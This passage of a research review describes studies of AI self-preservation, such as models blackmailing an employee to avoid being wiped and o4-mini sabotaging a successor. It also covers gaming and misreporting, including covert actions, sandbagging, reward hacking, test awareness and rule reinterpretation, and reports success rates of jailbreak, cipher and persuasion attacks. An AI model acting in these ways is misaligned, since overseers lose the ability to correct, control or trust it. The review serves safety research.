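They used these effects to evaluate tools that translate a model's hidden representations into readable descriptions. An agent received a transcript and a proposed edit and had to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Agents given any of three such tools did no better than an agent that had only the transcript. The tools often described both the relevant feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever indicated that one caused the other. Princeton's probe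 similarly predicts a refusal from hidden representations without identifying what in the request led to it.

Karvonen and colleagues had more success by training two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both models improved substantially on kinds of prompts absent from this training. In one kind, a question contained a hint about the answer, and the model had to say whether it would answer differently without the hint. The results were weaker and mixed when the researchers instead trained models to write free explanations of their behaviour. Models may therefore be better at making specific, checkable predictions about their behaviour than at giving general accounts of their reasons.

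Most of the behaviours in CHIVE were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story. Editing prompts also cannot show whether a cause works through the trace or independently of it. But the approach does work for behaviour that matters to safety. *why do models task game* (2026) investigated why models exploit loopholes in their tasks, and found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did so depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. Developers who know this can predict that the model will behave worse when it thinks nobody is checking, whatever reasons it writes down.

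## Training models to reason from written safety rules

In the experiments on longer thinking, models gained most when the prompt contained the rule they had to follow. But prompts rarely contain a company's whole safety policy, because processing it every time would be slow and expensive. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method teaches a model the text of the rules during training. The model should then recall the relevant rules while it thinks and apply them to requests unlike any in its training data.

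### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the method for the o-series, the company's first reasoning models. It has four steps:

1. Developers take a reasoning model that has trained only to be helpful. They give it a request together with the safety rules for that type of request, and it writes a reasoning trace and an answer. A second model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
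2. They delete the rules from the prompts. Each training example now consists of a request, a trace that cites the rules, and an answer.
3. They fine-tune the model on these examples. The rules are no longer in front of it, so it can reproduce the traces only by learning what the rules say.
4. They apply reinforcement learning, in which a grading model with access to the rules rewards good answers to further requests.

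Older methods use written rules only to decide which answers to reward. In Constitutional AI, for instance, one model judges answers against a list of principles, but the model being trained receives only those judgments. It has to infer the principles from examples, which many shortcuts could also fit.

OpenAI illustrates the method with a request encoded using the same 13-place letter shift that Zhao and colleagues used in their puzzles. The request asks how a pornographic website can take payments that the police can't trace. In its reasoning trace, o1 decoded the message, wrote that the user was trying to trick it, and went through the policy on helping people break the law. It then refused. Because the prompt was encoded, it contained none of the words that would trigger a refusal in a model that had learned only to refuse certain words.

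OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The o1 models resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer benign requests, so they were not simply more cautious. But they differ from the other models in many ways besides their safety training. The benign requests also came from XSTest, the easier of the two sets that Ri and colleagues later used.

OpenAI also reports strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios, and its researchers ran ablations. According to their paper's introduction, reprinted in the Chinese commentary *LLMs之o3*, fine-tuning on the traces gives the model a strong initial tendency to reason from the rules, and reinforcement learning refines that reasoning. Because both stages train the model to reason, researchers would have to compare the method with training on the same good answers without the traces to find out whether the reasoning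 is needed at all.

### Twenty-six tests of covert action

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a much harder test of the method. They wanted to study scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They did not think current models could scheme in a sustained way, so they measured covert actions instead. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

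The researchers wrote a short set of rules. The first is "No covert actions or strategic deception, directly or indirectly." Others require the model to treat doubtful cases as violations, and to refuse and alert a human if it can't comply. Two of the rules address recurring problems in this subject by stating that the rules also apply in unfamiliar situations and that no rationalization can override them.

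The researchers then applied deliberative alignment to o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI had already released. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes the training in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (Hobbhahn, 2025). In each training task, the model could not finish the job without breaking a rule, so the right response was to stop and say so. To keep the model from refusing everything, the researchers added nearly identical tasks that it could complete honestly.

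For fine-tuning, the researchers kept only examples in which the model acted honestly and cited the rules as its reason. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded only the model's actions, not its reasoning traces, to avoid distorting the traces as Google's accidental penalty did.

The training covered one narrow kind of covert action, secretly breaking a rule. The 26 test evaluations, with more than 180 environments, also covered sabotage, reward hacking, misreporting facts and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Different researchers had built them, using different methods. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives these results:

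| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Trace mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Both models took covert actions about 30 times less often. This is a large effect given that the researchers deliberately made the test conditions very different from the training conditions, and Hobbhahn had expected a smaller one.

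The thirtyfold reduction may overstate the change in behaviour, because the researchers counted a case only if a person reading the trace found a clear statement of covert intent, such as a plan to lie to reach a goal. Fine-tuning on traces selected for citing the rules could have made models less likely to admit such intent while they continued to act covertly. However, the researchers had also built the environments so that they could identify covert action from behaviour alone. Hobbhahn estimates that a less strict count would roughly double all the figures, leaving the thirtyfold reduction about the same.

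In the remaining failures, the model sometimes reasoned as though it had never seen the rules, and sometimes cited the rule against lying and then lied. In a few cases it invented a rule, for example claiming that the first rule told it to lie. Hobbhahn thinks these failures resemble motivated reasoning. He had the same impression of some o3 traces from before the training, in which the model acknowledged that it shouldn't lie but argued that the task was a special case.

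Results were also weaker in more ordinary conversations. An internal OpenAI test uses conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use, in which a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hasn't. Deception on this test fell by a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two reductions aren't directly comparable because it measured them differently, and says it doesn't fully understand the gap. Some of these false claims may be careless habits that the model doesn't recognise as covert, so it wouldn't apply a rule against covert action. Or the models may have behaved better on the 26 evaluations because those looked like tests.

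### Honest, or aware of being tested

A model could do well on all 26 evaluations either by avoiding deception everywhere or by avoiding it only when it seems to be in a deception test. The second policy is a shortcut that depends on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, so it fails only in real use.

After the training, models more often mentioned being tested (bottom row of the table). The researchers counted only explicit remarks, such as a statement that the situation was probably a test of honesty, and left out vaguer ones about a simulation.

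They then edited o3's traces to find out whether such remarks affect what the model does. When they removed the remarks from traces that mentioned a test and had the model continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. Covert actions fell from 24% to 18% when they inserted such remarks into traces that had none. These percentages come from selected cases in which covert action was common, so the 13% here is not the 13% in the table.

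This intervention directly changes o3's reasoning trace, and it shows that what o3 writes while thinking partly determines whether it deceives. Ri and colleagues found a different result for refusals, possibly because covert action takes more planning than refusing does.

We can set an upper limit on how much of the drop the models' explicit remarks about testing explain. After training, o3 mentioned a test in 4.5% of cases. If all of those cases would otherwise have ended in a covert action, its rate would have been 4.9% instead of 0.4%, still far below the original 13%. On the same assumption, o4-mini's rate would have been 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training, so these remarks could explain up to two thirds of its improvement.

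The true share is probably much smaller, because the remarks lowered covert action by 11 percentage points in the removal experiment, not by 100. If they have the same effect across all the evaluations, they account for about half a percentage point of each model's drop, which was 12.6 points for o3 and 8.4 for o4-mini.

These calculations cover only what the models wrote, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Nobody has measured how much unstated recognition contributed to the reduction, but the weaker result on realistic conversations is what one would expect if it contributed a good deal. Hobbhahn thinks test awareness very likely can't explain the whole reduction. The calculations support that only for awareness the models stated.

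### Awareness in newer models

Anti-scheming training is not the main source of evaluation awareness. Apollo Research also compared early and late versions of an experimental OpenAI model from a long reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The early version mentioned being tested in 2.0% of cases and the late version in 20.6%. According to Hobbhahn, the late version sometimes searched the computer for a file that might contain the grading program before it had looked at the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that autumn, mentioned being tested in 54% of cases on the strictest measure. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk given that November, reports a corresponding figure of 1 to 2% for the older Sonnet 3.7.

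In the two organisations' March 2026 follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. They use the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised instead of about the task itself. OpenAI found that metagaming increased in o3 and newer models during reinforcement learning for capabilities. The increase appeared in games and ordinary capability tests as well as in alignment tests. In July, Apollo Research reported that the reinforcement learning used for commercial models makes them more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards.

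If someone repeated the stress test on a current model, a low rate of covert action would therefore be weaker evidence than it was for o3. The ceiling above was informative only because so few of o3's traces mentioned a test. If half of a model's traces mentioned one, the same calculation would rule out almost nothing.

### A hidden goal and a long course of coding

The researchers also tested whether the training would work on a model that already had a bad goal. They first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage a successor they called GPT-5, although the model had no access to the real GPT-5. In test scenarios, the model took computing resources away from GPT-5 or set safety requirements too strict for GPT-5 to be released. It also became more covert in situations unrelated to GPT-5.

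Anti-scheming training made the model attempt sabotage much less often, and the remaining attempts tended to be open. In one case that Hobbhahn describes, the model reasoned that its rules forbade secret sabotage, announced that it was going to sabotage GPT-5, did so, and then emailed people to tell them. It had followed the letter of its rules, which concerned secrecy. This is still an improvement for a developer, since open sabotage is easy to stop.

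With further effort, the researchers could still find prompts that brought back the secret version. They had also tested an easier case, since nothing in the first round of training taught the model to resist the second round. A model that understood the purpose of the training might pretend to comply and keep its goal.

Developers often continue to train a model after its safety training, so the researchers tested whether the effect would last. They gave the trained o4-mini a long course of reinforcement learning, mostly on coding, with over 100 times as much computing as the anti-scheming training. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still well below the original 8.7%. The share of traces that cited the rules fell from 81.5% to 65.8%. In some traces, the model now identified a plan as covert but prioritized finishing the task.

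The trained model seems to have taken covert actions much less often than the original model, even when it didn't cite its rules. Before the coding course, 18.5% of its traces did not cite them. Even if all the covert actions occurred in those traces, the rate among them would be only 1.6%, compared with 8.7% for the original model. After the coding course, the same calculation gives at most 2.3%. The inference is loose, because the model may have left the rules out mainly where it had little incentive to deceive. But it suggests that part of the training's effect doesn't depend on the model citing the rules in writing.

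A direct test would be to delete the citations from the traces and see whether covert action returns, as the researchers did with remarks about testing. OpenAI states that reliance on the principles improves generalization, but neither its account nor Apollo Research's describes this test or compares the trained models with a version that learned the same honest actions without the reasons. The thirtyfold reduction is good evidence for the training as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the reasoning contributes.

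### The same requests with and without reasoning

A smaller study, *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to this comparison. It trained two versions of Llama 3.1 on the same harmful requests, with GPT-4o writing the responses for both. One version learned to refuse immediately. The other learned to think step by step, reflect on its thinking, give that thinking a safety score from 0 to 1 and refuse based on the score. As in deliberative alignment, the instructions for this reasoning were included when GPT-4o wrote the examples but left out when the model trained on them.

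The researchers then attacked both versions in ways that were absent from training. The table shows how often each attack obtained a harmful answer.

| Attack | 8B, refusals only | 8B, with reasoning | 70B, refusals only | 70B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Known jailbreak prompts | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Request presented as a cipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
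| Request put in the past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasive arguments | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

On plain requests, the two kinds of training gave almost the same result. Under the four unfamiliar attacks, training models to reason reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 16% for the smaller model and from 69% to 15% for the larger one. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model trained only to refuse learns the shortcut of reacting to a request's surface features. In support of this, known jailbreaks worked more often after the refusal-only models received about six times as many harmful examples, with the success rate on the smaller model rising from 31.5% to 45.5%.

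In an ablation, step-by-step thinking alone cut the cipher attack's success rate from 50% to 2.5%, but known jailbreaks still worked 30% of the time, hardly less than the 31.5% after training on refusals only. Adding reflection and a safety score cut the jailbreak success rate to 11%. In one remaining failure, the model described its draft as extremely harmful, gave it a score of zero and then produced it anyway. The rate fell to 4.5% only when training also tied the answer to the reasoning, which is how a trace becomes a mediator. The training examples for this version had the model state its score before answering and refuse because of it.

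Reasoning training also made the larger model better at applying a written rule it had never trained on. Wang and colleagues tested another attack, which builds up fictional roles and scenarios. It succeeded 94% of the time after refusal training and 58% after reasoning training. When they added a guideline about such roles to the prompt, the rates fell to 84% and 4%, respectively.

This is the best evidence so far that reasoning in the training data improves safety under distribution shift, but it has gaps. The researchers checked that the models could still code, do mathematics and use software tools. They did not test them on benign requests that look harmful, so some of the gain may be extra caution. The reasoning versions also use more computation before they answer.

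Training can also make models resist attacks without written reasoning. Two methods that directly change a model's internal representations did better than reasoning training on the hardest attack, which used persuasive arguments. When each method was applied to the same Llama model, the attack succeeded 26% of the time after reasoning training, and 2% and 4% of the time after the other two.

### Controls that favour reasoning less

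In other ablations, reasoning contributed less to safety and more to preserving ability. In *R1-ACT* (2025), training a reasoning model on bare refusals made it much safer but badly damaged its performance on reasoning problems. Adding a short structure for thinking about safety kept the safety gain without this damage. It also made the model refuse many harmless requests, a problem that adding 100 benign examples largely fixed. Lee and colleagues removed the safety reasoning from ThinkSafe's training data and retrained Qwen3-0.6B, their smallest Qwen model. Its average rate of harmful answers fell slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%, and its score on reasoning problems fell from 44% to 42%. The effect varied between models.

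Training a model to reason can even make it less safe. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compares models trained on the same mathematics questions and final solutions, either with or without long reasoning traces. Models trained with the traces complied with harmful requests in 67% of responses, compared with 31% after training without traces and 6% before any training. The models trained with traces had apparently learned to keep working at an obstacle until they got past it, and treated their own refusal policy as another obstacle. What a model learns to reason about evidently matters, since Wang and colleagues' traces had the opposite effect.

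Imitating good safety reasoning may not make a model safe either. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained small models on larger models' reasoning from written safety rules. The small models learned the style of reasoning but kept some of their original unsafe behaviour. They were also inconsistent. When a model gave a harmful answer to a request, it often answered safely in most of eight further attempts.

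Pathmanathan and Huang found that harmful answers had the internal representations closest to those of the model before the training. By generating eight answers and choosing the one least like the original model, they cut successful attacks by 28 to 35% on three benchmarks, and by 22 to 48% after reinforcement learning. They take this to mean that the harmful answers come from the original model. But the harmful answers might be closer simply because a carefully reasoned refusal is bound to differ from anything a model without reasoning would write. In either case, learning to write about the rules had not fully replaced the model's old behaviour.

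The form of the rules also matters. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) compares long, detailed safety codes with simple rules illustrated by example cases. Referring to the detailed codes made models consistently less helpful and only sometimes less harmful. Simple rules with cases led to safer behaviour that generalized better, which the paper attributes to models applying the rules less rigidly. A long list of prohibitions can encourage a model to match requests against the list without considering why each item is on it.

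The newest method includes the rules in the prompt when the model is in use. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (November 2026) trains models to reason about whatever principles appear in the prompt, then tests them on principles absent from training. The models committed fewer serious violations than models that were only given the principles in their instructions, including in finance and medicine, which the training had not covered. They also did better than models trained with Constitutional AI. The comparison with plain instructions is more informative because both models are given the same principles and differ in how they have learned to use them. The result is consistent with Wang and colleagues' added-guideline test, in which reasoning training helped most when the model was given a new written rule.

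## Training models on explanations of why conduct is right

Deliberative alignment trains a model to go through its rules in writing before it answers. Explanations may also help a model that writes nothing before it acts, by changing what it learns from its training examples. Those examples usually fit several lessons. A model trained to refuse to forge signatures might learn that forgery is wrong, that signatures are a dangerous subject, or that it should refuse anything that looks like a test. An explanation can specify which lesson the developers intended.

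### Objects that stand out in three ways

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues at DeepMind tested this idea in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021). They used reinforcement learning to train simulated agents, which started with no knowledge of language, to find the odd one out among four objects in a room.

In one version of the task, the right object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture. It might be a striped red triangle among plain blue squares. An agent earned a reward for picking it up and could identify it by any of the three features. The task given to the network that learned to tell stars from moons was ambiguous in the same way.

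The researchers then tested the agents in rooms where the unique features belonged to different objects. One object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique feature. The agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use.

Agents without explanations tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature for them to learn. Other agents were also trained to predict a sentence explaining why their choice was right or wrong. Each agent's explanations mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. In the test, these agents chose the object that stood out in the explained feature more than 85% of the time.

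Every agent received identical rewards and the explanations differed only in the feature they named, so the content of the explanations must have made the difference. However, all three features predicted the reward perfectly in training and the researchers chose which one to mention, so the explanations didn't reveal the true cause of the reward. An explanation that named an unintended feature would presumably have taught the wrong lesson just as effectively.

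Learning to predict explanations probably helped by changing the agent's internal representations. The part of the network that chose actions and the part that predicted sentences used the same memory. To predict a sentence about shape, the agent had to represent which object had an unusual shape, and it could then use that information to choose actions. Chen and colleagues found a similar benefit when robots learned to write reasoning traces. Giving the agents explanations as an input didn't help, perhaps because an agent can ignore an input more easily than something it has to predict. Explanations drawn at random from other rooms didn't help either.

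### Learning to experiment from recordings

The agents in that study learned by trial and error, whereas language models learn mostly by imitating text. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the three-feature task with agents that only imitated an expert. These agents also followed whichever feature their explanations had named.

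The 2023 study also tested whether an agent can learn to discover causes from recordings alone. These recordings showed an expert running experiments, not ordinary behaviour. Each episode had five variables, A to E, connected by a different set of causal links. The expert set each variable in turn, observed what changed, and then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible.

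In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly, but in the test episodes the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent carried out the experiments, found the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. It had learned a general procedure for finding causes, which works only if the agent can intervene during the test. A warehouse robot could perhaps use it to learn how a new door works, but a self-driving car can't safely use it to find out what happens when it fails to brake for a cyclist.

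Lampinen and colleagues then gave a written version of a related task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The model had to change features of objects to find out which feature earned the reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered, while in the test the third one did. Chinchilla succeeded when the examples included explanations and reasoning, but not when they showed only the actions and results.

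### Refusing bait for better reasons

Anthropic has since used explanations to correct a serious failure in its own models. The failure appeared in fictional dilemmas where a model could protect its goal by doing something harmful. In one, a model working as an email agent learned that an employee was going to wipe it and was having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed the employee over the affair.

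In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues attribute this behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all the safety data for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. They argue that when a model had to act as an agent, it fell back on expectations from its original training text, which includes much science fiction about dangerous AI. One piece of supporting evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

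The researchers tried to correct the behaviour by training Sonnet 4 further. They used Claude to write tens of thousands of scenarios that resembled the test, each with a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it had not used the unethical method. To produce a second set of responses, they gave the model extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only the scenarios and the responses, which discussed ethics at greater length.

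The table gives the average rate of harmful action in three test scenarios: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. It also includes a third kind of data, in which the model gives advice.

| Additional training data | Harmful action |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Refusing bait (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Refusing bait, with ethical deliberation (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
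| Refusing bait, with ethical deliberation (85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting step | 19% |

Demonstrations alone removed about a third of the harmful behaviour, and demonstrations with ethical deliberation removed most of it. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because the results were similar when the researchers cut the data sets to 8,000 transcripts each.

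But both sets contained some reasons. In a published sample from the first set, the model refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity and might create unpredictable risks. The two sets may also differ in what the model does. The extra instructions were to be open and leave final decisions to humans, and in a sample from the second set the model plans to document the problem and object openly. The filter checked only that the model hadn't misbehaved. A stricter comparison would keep the actions the same and remove only the explanations.

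### Advice to people with dilemmas

Training on scenarios that resemble a test may improve the test result without improving much else. Training on the bait scenarios brought no such improvement on a broader automated assessment of Claude's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a data set in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model explains what it would do and why.

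In one example, a security architect at a power company asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Attacks are now too fast for people to review. Claude declines to choose a number because it doesn't know the grid and the decision should involve operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers and warns that a higher limit could allow a larger failure if nobody has fixed the cause.

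Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well on the bait scenarios as training on 85 million tokens of data built to resemble those scenarios. The model trained on advice also had the best overall result on the broader assessment. This is good evidence that what a model learns from talking about someone else's dilemma can carry over to a very different situation, where it faces its own dilemma and can act with email and other tools.

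All of this training data contained explanations addressed to the user and no private thinking. The results therefore show that training on explanations can change a model's later actions, but not whether thinking before an action makes it safer. After the advice training, a model facing the blackmail scenario wrote out five options and chose to accept being wiped. Testing whether the choice depended on what it wrote would require editing that text, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did with o3's remarks about being tested.

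The last row of the table complicates the case for explanations. To produce the advice, Claude first wrote a response under an instruction to follow the constitution. A fresh copy of Claude then read the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to match it more closely. Training on the first drafts barely reduced harmful action, even though they also answered ethical dilemmas and came from a model instructed to answer well. Skipping a different step, which improved the users' questions, raised the rate of harmful action only to 2%.

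So training on responses that include explanations is not enough. Rewriting may have improved the reasons, but it may also have changed the advice or made it more consistent across examples. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their ablation directly supports the more limited conclusion that the quality of the responses matters a great deal.

### The same cheeses, different values

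Explanations can also come before the examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add a stage between a model's original training on general text and its fine-tuning on examples of good conduct. In this stage the model trains on documents that discuss its spec, a written description of how it should behave and why. The documents look like ordinary writing and contain no conversations with the model.

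In a simple demonstration, Li and colleagues trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a belief that good things should be affordable, and the other's attributed them to support for America. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements of these preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions.

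This training has the same structure as the three-feature task, with values in place of colour and shape. The examples are consistent with more than one lesson, and the explanation shows which one is intended.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to safety. They wrote a spec that explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. The spec also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The models were trained first on documents about the spec, then on single-turn conversations that followed it. In the test, they acted as email agents that discovered they might be replaced and could prevent it by leaking data or endangering an employee. The comparison in the middle row uses the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, with chain-of-thought but without the documents.

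| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, harmful action | Qwen3-32B, harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with chain-of-thought | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The test differs from the training conversations more in format than in subject. It is a long task with tools instead of a single exchange, but the spec already covers self-preservation, which the model has a chance to act on in the test. Training on the documents or the conversations alone worked much worse than training on both. On Qwen3, the documents also stopped helping once there was enough training data. With up to 80,000 conversations that included chain-of-thought, harmful action fell close to zero with or without the documents.

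Another of their experiments separates reasons from rules more carefully, using three specs with the same five rules. The first states only the rules, the second adds the values and motives behind them, and the third instead adds detailed subrules until it is as long as the second. The training data for each spec contains the same number of tokens.

Adding subrules and adding explanations both reduced harmful action in new situations, so part of the benefit of explanations may come from more guidance of any kind. Explanations were better than subrules at preventing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. This occurred in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5 with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Learning a rule's purpose may make a model less likely to reinterpret the rule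 in a way that contradicts that purpose.

### Character, variety and recognition of the test

Anthropic's training data may work for reasons other than its explanations. For example, it could change the model's idea of what kind of AI it is. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on 14 million tokens of fiction in which an AI behaves as the constitution describes. Harmful action fell significantly, even though the stories didn't involve blackmail or resemble the test scenarios. Training on a much larger collection of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on such stories, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 more stories reduced harmful behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. These showed characters setting boundaries, handling criticism and staying calm, many of them in ordinary difficult conversations.

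The stories don't show whether character or explanation matters more, because they also describe why the characters act as they do. Comparing them with stories that keep the same actions but leave out the motives would help separate the two. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

More varied training data can help even without explanations. The researchers took training conversations containing harmful requests, left the requests unchanged, and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model never needed. Harmful action in the bait scenarios then fell somewhat faster during reinforcement learning. The model may have learned that its usual standards also apply when it has tools. This can't be the main reason the advice data worked, because that data consisted only of conversations.

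The models might also have learned to recognise a test. Sonnet 4 could not have remembered the blackmail scenario from its original training text, because Anthropic trained it on that text before publishing the scenario. But training on thousands of similar traps could teach a model to recognise traps in general, which would explain why the bait data helped so little on the broader assessment. Recognition is less likely to explain the advice data's results, because that data looks very different from the test. Still, a model could learn to behave well when it faces an obvious moral dilemma, and real harm often occurs without one.

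The public scenarios are no longer very useful for checking these results on newer models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes 48 runs of a blackmail and an espionage scenario on four commercial models, with and without a method meant to improve their ethical reasoning. None of the runs ended in a harmful action, so the method had no harmful behavior to reduce. The paper suggests that companies' training now covers these well-known scenarios, and it calls for harder, less public ones.

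### Attempts by Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports broadly similar results with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers trained the model on advice for difficult situations, rewritten to show a list of desirable traits. They tested it on conversations with a simulated therapy client who had delusions, tasks that rewarded breaking constraints, threats to the model's autonomy, and five-turn conversations in which another model tried to make it violate a trait. Training on the advice improved the results on all four tests. Training on documents about the traits improved most of them, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities.

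In early versions of Google's document training, the model learned to list the traits before it reliably showed them in conversation. Such data can also easily teach an unintended lesson. After training on many examples in which it sensibly asked for clarification, the model began asking for clarification when someone wanted to know what 1 + 1 is. These results confirm that advice can transfer to unfamiliar situations, but not that the explanations cause the transfer, because Google did not compare the advice with a version without explanations.

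OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reported a much less favourable result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of documents written by another team. The documents described AIs that faced a choice, behaved well and had reasons for avoiding the alternative. A second copy trained on documents in which the AIs behaved badly, and a third skipped this stage. OpenAI then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, without any safety training.

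The good documents improved answers to questions close to the documents. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on either set generally behaved at least as well as the third copy, and the bad documents helped more than the good ones on one test of concern for human well-being. On tasks with tools, the three copies were about equal on average, although the good documents produced better behaviour than the bad ones in the blackmail scenario.

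If stories about bad AI can improve behaviour too, the benefit in those tests can't depend on learning good reasons. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment failures more salient to the model, which could help it learn better behaviour later. It also notes that the documents might make models more aware of being tested.

Differences in later training may explain much of the disagreement between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the effect of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, but its tasks were about avoiding harm and so reinforced what the documents taught, whereas OpenAI's training rewarded correct solutions. Li and colleagues also found that documents alone weren't enough and worked best when combined with examples of good conduct.

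### What happens when later training disagrees

Two further studies trained models on explanations or rules and then gave them contrary examples or rewards. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) first re-measured the models that Li and colleagues had released. They confirmed the large effect on Qwen2.5, which acted harmfully in 3% of cases, compared with 48% when trained only on conversations with chain-of-thought. On Qwen3 the advantage was smaller, with rates of 11% and 14%.

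They then invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. Some models trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter, and others on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. Both groups then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. Consistent with the cheese result, when the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after the charter documents and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the others.

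But the effect was fragile. When 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the charter model followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change. Some smaller models trained by reinforcement learning quoted the charter in their reasoning traces and then chose the cheapest crew.

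Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that the examples never demonstrate. The examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, the charter documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Replacing the worked cases of those clauses with general descriptions reduced the gain. This weakens the hope that principles will cover situations nobody thought to demonstrate. However, the documents mostly described the rules and the clerk's duty to follow them, and gave little argument for why the rules were right. Better reasons might have generalized more reliably.

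In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) compared different reasons for the same rules. Roger works at Anthropic, and Khursheed and Morris at MATS, a research training programme. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on three constitutions. One gave no reason for its five rules. Another told the model to follow them because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from American interests. For example, it said the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

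They then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps of this training. Models that had learned a constitution reached 60% after 60 steps, but caught up with the original model by step 120. The kind of reason made little difference. In another experiment, models that had learned either of the two constitutions with reasons still learned to cheat on coding tasks when the training rewarded it.

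The constitutions did affect how the models justified their harmful answers. In 92% of these answers, the reasoning traces included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model after the same training was 34%. This is the motivated reasoning that Howe and Carroll described, but here the models had learned the rules instead of reading them in a prompt.

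This result may not contradict Li and colleagues' finding that explanations prevent policy misuse, because Li and colleagues tested models that hadn't been rewarded for misbehaving, while Khursheed and colleagues put theirs under strong pressure to misbehave. The reasons also differ in quality. National advantage is a weak reason to avoid hurting someone, and a model can easily conclude that one harmful answer won't affect national advantage. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

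### Teaching models to predict consequences

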